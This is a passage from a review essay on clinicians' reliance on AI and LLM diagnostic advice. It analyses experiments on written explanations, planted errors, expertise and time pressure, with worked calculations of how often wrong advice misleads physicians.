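A reader can check whether the steps of a rationale agree with one another without knowing anything about the patient. For example, a rationale might give a valve area of 0.8 square centimetres, state that an area under 1.0 means severe stenosis, and conclude that the stenosis is severe. Those steps are consistent, but they don't fit the patient if the ultrasound report gives 1.3. Because the physician can see that the steps agree just by reading, she may feel she has checked the rationale, even though she would have to open the report to find the error.

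In an experiment on moral judgements, Park and colleagues found that whether a flaw is detected depends on its type. They started with sound reasoning and made one change to some of the texts.

| Change to the reasoning | Readers who reported an error (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 16% (10% to 20%) |
| Left out a necessary step or fact | 39% (33% to 47%) |
| Added a contradiction | 69% (63% to 75%) |
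| Added an invented detail | 66% (60% to 73%) |

Readers could find contradictions within the text. They could also find invented details fairly easily, because the picture and description were in front of them. When a detail was omitted, the text still read smoothly, and readers agreed with its conclusion almost as often as they did with the intact version's. These readers had been told to decide whether there was an error, which is more prompting than clinicians usually get. Clinicians would also find invented details harder to catch, because the evidence is somewhere in the record rather than beside the text.

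### The chest X-ray experiment

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the main earlier clinical test of written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each examined 80 images. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The suggestion came alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, or with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

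Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gave four cases.

| | Explanation rated more correct | Explanation rated less correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI's finding is right | Convincing (example: pneumonia) | Confusing (example: inhaled food or fluid) |
| AI's finding is wrong | Misleading (example: bleeding into the air sacs) | Revealing (example: partly collapsed lung) |

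An explanation can be largely correct and still support a wrong finding. For instance, it may accurately describe a cloudy area in the lower lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. "More correct" is also relative, because the better-rated half could still contain errors.

A wrong finding misled participants most when it came with a highly rated written explanation. In those cases, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Across all wrong findings, participants who saw only a written explanation were about 7 points less accurate than those who also saw a heat map, and 6 points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map.

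Written explanations seem to have made people more likely to agree with the AI in general. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, readers of text did 6 to 7 points better than people in the other two explanation conditions, because they accepted the finding anyway. These gains and losses cancelled out, so overall accuracy was similar in all four conditions. Explanation quality also affected readers of text less than it affected people who saw heat maps.

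Participants nevertheless preferred the text. They believed the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the same system produced every finding. The system had learned to write from sentences in real radiology reports, so its text probably resembled what participants were used to reading from colleagues.

Adding a heat map to the text prevented much of the harm. When explanation quality matched the correctness of the finding, people given both were 7 points more accurate than people given text alone. The heat map probably helped because it gave them something to compare with the X-ray. If the text describes the left lung and the heat map marks the right, the reader has a reason to look again.

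*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

### Contradictions as warnings

Kim and colleagues tested which features of a response affect people's willingness to accept it. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

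| Theta's response | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(Agreement with wrong answers is high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, whereas sources increased agreement with its right answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones. The sources were real and generally accurate, and participants who opened at least one did better, but 189 of the 308 never opened any. Sources may also help less when they appear to support the wrong answer, as they did for the dermatology physicians who then gave up correct diagnoses.

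By chance, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining. This estimate rests on only three questions, which may have been easier than the other nine.

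Readers in Si and colleagues' experiment also relied on contradictions to spot errors. Among those who rejected a wrong explanation and got the answer right, the most common reason for rejecting it was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (41%).

A developer who makes an LLM's rationales more consistent may therefore remove a useful warning. Suppose an LLM produces 100 wrong answers and 25 of the rationales contradict themselves, as in Kim and colleagues' materials. If physicians behaved like the participants in that experiment, they would accept about 80 of the wrong answers. Removing every contradiction without correcting any answers would raise this to 83. The increase is small, and also correcting four of the 25 answers with contradictory rationales would offset it.

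Editing out contradictions can do more harm when the physician is good at noticing them. If she accepted only 20% of the self-contradictory rationales, she would accept about 67 of the 100 wrong answers before the editing. The editing step would then have to correct 19 of the 25 self-contradictory answers for her to accept no more wrong answers than before. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether the LLM uses a contradiction to reconsider its diagnosis or merely rewrites the contradictory sentence.

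Contradictions are an unreliable warning of a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues caution that readers may not notice them in long, specialised texts, and most clinical rationales are both long and specialised. Recchia and colleagues found that people who overcame a chatbot's wrong answer had often done so by questioning it until it contradicted itself. They warn that this won't work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another.

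### When an explanation exposes a wrong answer

There is a reasonable case that explanations make wrong answers easier to spot. A rationale has to contain specific facts and inferences, and a wrong diagnosis should need at least one bad step to support it. The physician can find that step and reject the conclusion. In Kayser and colleagues' "revealing" case, for example, poor explanations helped participants recognise wrong findings.

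For this to work, rationales for wrong answers have to look worse than rationales for right ones. Let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, r the share of right answers whose rationale convinces the physician, and w the share of wrong answers whose rationale convinces her. The probability that an answer is right, given that its rationale convinced her, is:

a × r ÷ (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

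Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a clinician finds 90% of the rationales for right answers convincing. If she also finds 85% of the rationales for wrong answers convincing, then an answer whose rationale convinces her has an 81% chance of being right, barely above the original 80%. If she finds only 30% of the rationales for wrong answers convincing, that chance is 92%. Making every rationale more persuasive increases both percentages, so it can make her more confident without helping her much to tell right answers from wrong ones.

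*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides figures close to these quantities. Its participants, 25 in each condition, had finished high school and judged AI answers to university-entrance problems in science and mathematics that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and, the reported figures imply, about 53% of the wrong ones. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers but still only about 53% to 55% of the wrong ones.

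Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning persuades people without informing them. That conclusion is harsher than their figures support, because acceptance rose almost entirely for right answers. People who read arguments for and against each answer were just as accurate overall (60%) but accepted fewer of the wrong answers (about 47%). With about 200 judgements in each condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

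Physicians have the knowledge that these participants lacked, but the clinical results don't show that they use rationales to find errors. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians diagnosed each patient unaided, then again after seeing ChatGPT's ten suggestions, and again after reading its reasoning. When the correct disease wasn't among the suggestions, their diagnoses often failed to improve and sometimes got worse, even after they read the reasoning. However, the researchers counted "no better" and "worse" together, and a physician who recognised that all ten suggestions were wrong might still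 not have improved her diagnosis, because she would have had to think of the rare disease herself.

The opposite view is strongest when the flaw is visible in the text, or when the reader has the relevant evidence at hand and can interpret it. A misquoted valve area meets that condition if the reader has the ultrasound report open, but an overlooked arrhythmia probably doesn't.

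## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

Results vary widely between experiments. In one study, inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whereas in another, wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of primary care physicians. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers set up their comparisons and what they counted, so the details of each experiment matter more than its headline figure.

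### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference material, both or neither.

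Half the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. Each physician saw the cases in random order, which made it harder to spot a pattern.

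For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the single most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the planted errors. In the registered marking scheme, most items earn a point or less, but the most likely diagnosis earns 18 points if it is the best answer and 9 if it is only reasonable. With one finding for and one against each diagnosis, 30 points would be available, 18 of them for the most likely diagnosis. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the same answer only two points out of what would have been 23.

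Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). The spread of these scores suggests that nearly every answer earned full marks or none, so the averages are close to the share of cases diagnosed correctly.

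These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, its accuracy on the cases with flawed advice was only about 62%. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

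But the trial doesn't show how many physicians were misled, because no group worked without ChatGPT. A physician who ignored every recommendation would still have scored lower than the group that got correct advice, because she would have missed the help it gave them. If, for example, unaided physicians would have diagnosed 75% of the three cases with flawed advice correctly, about 16 points of the 29-point gap between 62% and 90.5% would be missing help and only 13 would be harm.

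The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that all the participants had received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial's researchers later tested a warning on 72 physicians (see the section on remedies). GPT-4o is well behind current LLMs, which make fewer mistakes, but this matters less here because the researchers planted the mistakes themselves.

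*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes) describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received AI advice on written neurocritical-care cases. They made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was wrong, compared with 2.0% when it was sound.

### Earlier experiments with mammograms and chest X-rays

Before researchers tested written advice from LLMs, the best-known evidence came from medical images. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared it. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

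| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists did almost as well as the most experienced when the AI's suggestions were correct, but got fewer than half as many mammograms right as that group when the suggestions were wrong. Results with correct suggestions alone would therefore make experience seem to matter little. The comparison is again between right and wrong advice, so the drop in accuracy reflects the loss of correct help as well as the harm done by wrong advice. Sánchez adds that the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and that the radiologists' answers had no real consequences.

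A second 2023 experiment, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, did include a baseline without AI. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients had respiratory failure. The clinicians saw case descriptions with chest X-rays, and an AI model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas the model had used.

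The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the map should have realised that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were about 73% accurate on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not correct this. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is trying to communicate. For example, highlighted bones on an X-ray are a clue only to a clinician who knows that the map shows what drove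 the model's answer.

These experiments tested commission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) for the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the AI made unusually many errors on its images. But because the baseline was reading without AI, losing correct AI help can't explain the 32-point drop, which is larger than the drop in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

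### Physicians who held their ground

The main opposing evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes expertise as a firewall against wrong advice.

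Each participant saw 12 photographs of skin. The laypeople decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was correct on ten of the 12. The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses without knowing the patient's age or history, and their AI was correct about 79% of the time. Participants saw the AI's diagnosis in one of four formats: with only a confidence figure, with a heat map, with similar images, or with an explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images.

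One model made the diagnoses, and the researchers then asked another, GPT-4V, to justify all of them, including the wrong ones, in short bullet points. Because every explanation was written to justify a diagnosis already made, the experiment is a good test of persuasive text, though of a few lines rather than a page.

For laypeople, LLM explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The confidence figure alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6 in the same two cases. Replacing the figure with an explanation therefore added 4.8 points of benefit and 6.5 points of harm. If those effects held at other error rates, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than the confidence figure alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This is why overall accuracy rose most with LLM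 explanations, even though they also lowered accuracy most when the AI was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by an estimated 2 percentage points or so at most in each of the four formats, and none of the changes was statistically significant. LLM explanations also made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. If physicians are less sure of the answers they get wrong, they have a reason to seek a second opinion on those cases.

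However, the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Working alone, they put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Suppose people know the right answer unaided in a share b of cases, and wrong advice overturns a share s of those answers. Their accuracy then falls by:

b × s

The laypeople were right about 70% of the time unaided, so a fall of 21 points means that wrong advice with an LLM explanation overturned about 30% of their correct answers. If the physicians had been as easy to sway, their accuracy would have fallen by 30% of 11.5%, or about 3.5 points. Roughly 38 of them saw LLM explanations, with two or three wrong diagnoses each, so the whole group would have lost about three correct answers, too few for an experiment to detect reliably. The physicians' accuracy didn't fall in any of the four formats, which is somewhat better evidence that they were harder to sway,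 since at the laypeople's rate they would have lost around ten correct answers altogether.

Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. A physician who first typed "eczema" for a Lyme disease rash, then changed it to the AI's suggestion, which was also wrong, would count as unaffected. Such switches may have been common, because the physicians were clearly willing to adopt the AI's diagnoses. The AI's help raised the share of correct first choices by 21.5 percentage points, almost tripling it.

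The few physicians who knew the answer seem to have mostly kept it, but how often the rest accepted a wrong diagnosis is unknown. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead researcher suggests that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's answer against their training. That may be true of dermatologists, but it fits these physicians badly, since the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

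### Small losses among large gains

In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower task. With AI assistance, clinicians changed some correct answers to wrong ones but corrected many more wrong answers. Carotid plaques are fatty deposits in the neck arteries, which doctors classify by composition and stroke risk. Four radiologists classified the plaques of 200 patients from written MRI reports, without seeing the images. They worked first alone, then with the LLMs Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, in sessions six weeks apart. The prompts gave the models the official criteria and told them to identify the plaque's components from the reported signals, then use those components to assign a class.

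With help from DeepSeek-R1, the two junior radiologists agreed with an expert panel 87.75% of the time, up from 61.75%, and the two senior radiologists 92.25% of the time, up from 77%. But the junior radiologists also changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%). Most of these changes involved borderline classes. In 12 of them, a radiologist moved a plaque up to the class for bleeding or a broken surface, which usually prompts closer investigation, and in four, a radiologist moved a plaque down from that class.

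The 4.1% is a share of all readings, like the negative consultation rates described earlier. The table below shows the same 33 reversals as a share of other totals, assuming that all of them occurred with DeepSeek-R1. That model agreed with the panel in about 87% of a larger set of cases.

| Readings counted | Approximate number | Share that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All readings by junior radiologists | 800 | 4% |
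| Readings they had got right alone | 494 | 7% |
| Readings with wrong advice | 101 | 33% |
| Readings they had got right alone, with wrong advice | 62 | 53% |

The last two rows are rough estimates. They assume that wrong advice caused every reversal, but people also change their answers when they reread a report weeks later. A second session without AI would have shown how often this happens. The last row also assumes that the radiologists, working alone, were as accurate on the cases the LLM got wrong as on the other cases. If those cases were harder for them too, they had fewer correct answers to reverse, and the true rate was higher than the estimate.

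Which rate to use depends on the question. The first is useful for judging whether the radiologists did better overall with the LLM, and they plainly did. By subtraction, about 240 readings went from wrong to right, seven times as many as went from right to wrong. The last rate is more relevant to a hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the LLM's mistakes. It suggests that a junior radiologist who would have been right alone may defer to the LLM about half the time when it disagrees.

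Wang and colleagues' comparison also somewhat favours the LLM. The panel judged each case by the most reasonable reading of the report's text, the same material the LLM had, so a misleading report would not count against the LLM. The radiologists always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of their improvement. With only two radiologists at each level, one unusually compliant radiologist could change the results considerably.

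### What expertise protects against

The evidence mostly suggests that expertise protects clinicians against wrong AI advice, but only partly. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Wang and colleagues also found reversals among senior radiologists.

Experts know the right answer more often before seeing the AI's advice, and they may also hold on to it more firmly when the AI disagrees. Studies that report only final accuracy don't separate these two effects. In the mammogram study, for example, experienced radiologists might have resisted wrong suggestions better, or they might have known more of the answers to begin with.

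To isolate the role of expertise, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They classed participants as deferential if they got answers right only when the AI was right. A larger share of students than physicians were deferential, and participants with greater skill in dermatology tended to be less deferential. Deferential participants had also been less accurate before they saw any advice, so the researchers warned that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

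This result follows partly from the definition, though. Each physician saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and so of looking deferential. A less skilled physician who ignored the AI would be even more likely to do so. To measure deference separately from skill, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's particular wrong answer.

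A clinician may also lack expertise in the task at hand. The primary care physicians had six years of experience on average but still struggled to identify a rash from a photograph. Expertise therefore protects clinicians least outside their own specialty, where they have the most reason to consult an LLM.

Clinicians also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that is right, replacing the LLM with a confident colleague would not remove the problem. But an LLM can give far more opinions in a day than a colleague, and a hospital may use the same LLM in every ward, so a mistake the LLM repeats can reach many more patients.

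### Why there is no single rate

The studies differ in nearly every feature that could affect the result.

| Study | Task | Wrong advice | Form of the advice | Participants | Outcome with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnose written cases | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Optional LLM recommendation | Physicians trained in AI | 76% top-diagnosis score across all six cases, compared with 91% for error-free advice |
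| Dratsch and colleagues | Rate mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | Suggested rating | Radiologists at three levels of experience | 20% to 46% correct, compared with 80% to 82% for right suggestions |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Find the cause of respiratory failure | Systematic, from biased models | Likelihood rating, with a heat map for half | Hospital clinicians | 11 points less accurate than alone |
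| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Name a skin disease | About 21% | Diagnosis in four formats, one with LLM text | Primary care physicians | No significant change from 11.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, laypeople | Tell melanoma from a mole | 2 of 12 | Same four formats | Laypeople | 21 points less accurate than alone with LLM text |
| Wang and colleagues | Classify plaques from reports | About 13% with DeepSeek-R1 | LLM classification following written criteria | Junior radiologists | 4.1% of all readings went from right to wrong |

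The same behaviour can look much worse when the comparison is with correct advice rather than no advice. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models lowered accuracy by 11 points compared with no AI, but by 14 to 16 points compared with the accurate model. For Xu and colleagues' laypeople, the fall was 21 points, but almost 35 compared with correct advice. Qazi and colleagues' trial and the mammogram study report only the gap from correct advice, so their figures are comparable with the 35-point fall, not the 21-point one.

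The studies also involved different kinds of mistakes. Qazi and colleagues planted errors and chose how plausible to make them, and slightly subtler ones could have produced a much larger effect. DeepSeek-R1 made its own mistakes, which seem to have misled radiologists mostly where the report was ambiguous and a careful human might have erred too. In the dermatology study, people outperformed the AI when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected, but the AI did better when the signs were subtle. The same clinicians would therefore look more or less vigilant depending on the mix of test cases.

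Frequent errors could make people more careful or wear them down. Half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' flawed group contained an error, as did 30% of the findings that Kayser and colleagues showed their X-ray readers. A physician who catches a mistake early may check the rest more carefully, so these experiments may understate how often physicians would miss a rare error at work. To guard against this, the mammogram study started with ten correct suggestions, and it found some of the largest effects. No experiment here varied only the error rate, so the size of its effect is unknown.

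How easily clinicians can check the advice probably matters too, but it can't explain the results alone. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had each case in front of them, reference material, and an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. They were better placed to check the advice than most doctors in a clinic, but its errors still lowered their scores.

A hospital can't apply a rate from any of these studies to its own patients. Suppose its LLM is wrong in 5% of cases, and wrong advice makes its physicians 13 percentage points less likely to reach the right diagnosis than they would have been alone, as in the illustration for Qazi and colleagues' trial. These errors would lower accuracy across all patients by less than one point, and any reasonable benefit from correct advice would outweigh that. If wrong advice made physicians 40 points less likely to be right, overall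 accuracy would fall by two points. The hospital could learn which figure is closer to its own only by comparing its records of clinicians' unaided judgements with what they decide after seeing the LLM's mistakes.

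## What does time pressure do to checking?

A physician has to read a rationale before she can check it, and reading alone can use up most of an appointment. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 1,500-word rationale takes more than six minutes. According to *Trends in clinical workload in UK primary care 2005–2019*, British general practitioners' face-to-face consultations averaged between 8.2 and 8.5 minutes from 2011 to 2019. *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* gives an average of 18 minutes for primary care visits in the United States.

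| Length of rationale | Reading time | Share of an 8.4-minute UK consultation | Share of an 18-minute US visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 50 seconds | 10% | 5% |
| 500 words (about a page) | 2.1 minutes | 25% | 12% |
| 1,500 words | 6.3 minutes | 75% | 35% |

These times cover reading only. If the rationale cites twelve findings and the physician needs 30 seconds to find each one in the record, checking them adds six minutes. The reading times are probably too low for medical text, because longer words slow readers down. A physician who gets through 1,500 words in two minutes is probably skipping some of them, since reading them all would require three times the average speed.

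She could read the rationale before or after the appointment, but she has little time then either. The American paper cites an estimate that primary care clinicians would need 27 hours a day to give a typical group of patients all the care that guidelines recommend.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's output by weighing, often subconsciously, the time and effort it would take against the benefit. On this view, people choose to over-rely on AI when checking seems too much trouble, and they should do so less often when checking gets easier or mistakes matter more.

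A simple version of this calculation uses three quantities. Let p be the physician's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, d the chance that she would catch an error if she checked, and L the loss from a missed error, expressed as the minutes of her own time she would give up to avoid it. Checking is worth her while if it takes less than:

p × d × L

Suppose a clinician thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time, expects to catch 60% of its errors and counts each missed error as a loss of 60 minutes, roughly the time she would spend sorting out a mistaken referral. Checking is then worth up to 1.8 minutes of her time. If she believes the error rate is 1%, it is worth only about 20 seconds, and she could not read 1,500 words in either time.

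The patient has far more to lose than an hour. If the woman with moderate stenosis has an unnecessary valve operation, she bears the risks of surgery, and her untreated anaemia may continue to make her breathless. The table shows the result if the physician values the loss at ten hours instead.

| Physician's estimate of the AI's error rate | Worthwhile checking time if the loss is 60 minutes | If the loss is 600 minutes |
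|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1% | 22 seconds | 3.6 minutes |

Even at ten hours, it is worthwhile for a physician to read the whole 1,500-word rationale only if she thinks the AI is wrong fairly often. She can therefore spend what seems to her a sensible amount of time checking, even when it is much too little given what is at stake for the patient.

Time pressure reduces how long checking is worthwhile, because each minute a clinician spends on it delays other patients. If she counts every minute of delay double, the 1.8 minutes of worthwhile checking fall to 0.9. Time pressure also lowers her chance of catching an error. If a one-minute check would catch only 20% of errors, with an error rate of 5% and a loss of 60 minutes per missed error, the check is worth 0.6 minutes. That is less than the minute it takes, so she may reasonably not start. A modest cut in the time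 available could therefore lead her to stop checking altogether.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account in five studies, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this overreliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more, and people followed wrong answers less often when a correct answer paid more.

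The researchers think that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Their example is estimating the calories in a photographed meal, where adding up the AI's guesses for each ingredient is hardly easier than guessing the total. Checking an LLM's rationale may or may not take less effort than doing the task, depending on the error, since a misquoted ultrasound is quick to check and an omission is not.

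A maze has a definite solution, and everything needed to check it is on the screen, so these studies may overstate how much motivation helps. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did check, some for extra pay, and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The most direct clinical evidence on time limits comes from the tumour-cell experiment. In it, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, made their estimates first alone and then with AI predictions. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the 20 images and no limit for the rest. The AI was a real system that detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the others. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024)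 reports the first results, and *Stuck on Suggestions* extends the analysis.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. A pathologist who overestimates the share may order the test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and then trust a false negative result.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
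|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements abandoned for wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and the AI seems to have made up for some of that loss. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases with or without the time limit, but 19 such cases in each condition are too few to rule out a real difference. Even if every estimate were independent of the others, the results would be compatible with a rise from 7% to 11%.

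Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, because the overturned estimates were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4). This evidence is weak because chance could easily produce a gap of this size between two sets of 19 estimates with errors that varied so widely (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points).

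The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 is statistically significant. In a separate regression, the weight of the AI's prediction in the final estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring on the AI under time pressure.

Inconsistency in the experts' own estimates could also raise both measures. The reliance score is the distance between an expert's two estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from her second estimate to the AI's figure. It ignores direction, so an expert who first says 30%, sees an AI prediction of 50% and then says 20% scores 0.25 even though she moved away from the AI. Hurried estimates are less accurate and probably less consistent from one session to the next, which by itself would tend to raise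 the score. An erratic first estimate also predicts the second less well, so its weight in the regression would fall. A second unaided round under the countdown would show how much of the increase comes from this inconsistency.

The increase is also modest, similar in size to the effect of experience. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of years in the field.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 2024) looked for confirmation bias in what appear to be the same data. Experts whose first estimate was wrong followed the AI more closely when its prediction was near that estimate. The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it, even though reliance on the AI rose overall. This may be because comparing the two figures takes time, so hurried experts moved towards the AI's figure whether or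 not it was close to their own.

The AI in this experiment gave a percentage, with pictures of the cells it had detected and some example images, so the experts had no argument to read. They also had no clinical information about the patients and may have been less diligent than they are at work.

### Why time limits don't always increase reliance

Outside medicine, the psychologist Stephen Rice and colleagues reported in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) that people depended more on an automated aid when time was short. Rice, Keller and colleagues found the same in a simulation of spotting targets from a drone, reported in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009). The extra dependence improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. Time pressure helped people using the reliable aid because those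 with more time tended to overrule it and do worse than it would have done alone. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) reports that the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey as evidence that people instead rely less on an aid when time is short. Its participants searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds each. When the aid gave its advice before they looked, the shorter limit harmed performance as much with the aid as without it. Hurried people apparently didn't rely on the aid enough to make up for the lost time. When the advice came after they had looked, the shorter limit harmed performance only for people without the aid. This second result is consistent with people using the advice to compensate for a rushed inspection, so it is poor evidence of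 lower reliance.

Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that an automated aid gave similar protection against time pressure in a simulated medical task, where people looked for letters hidden in an image. A short time limit made people perform worse when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They inspected less of the image when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. The person and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone.

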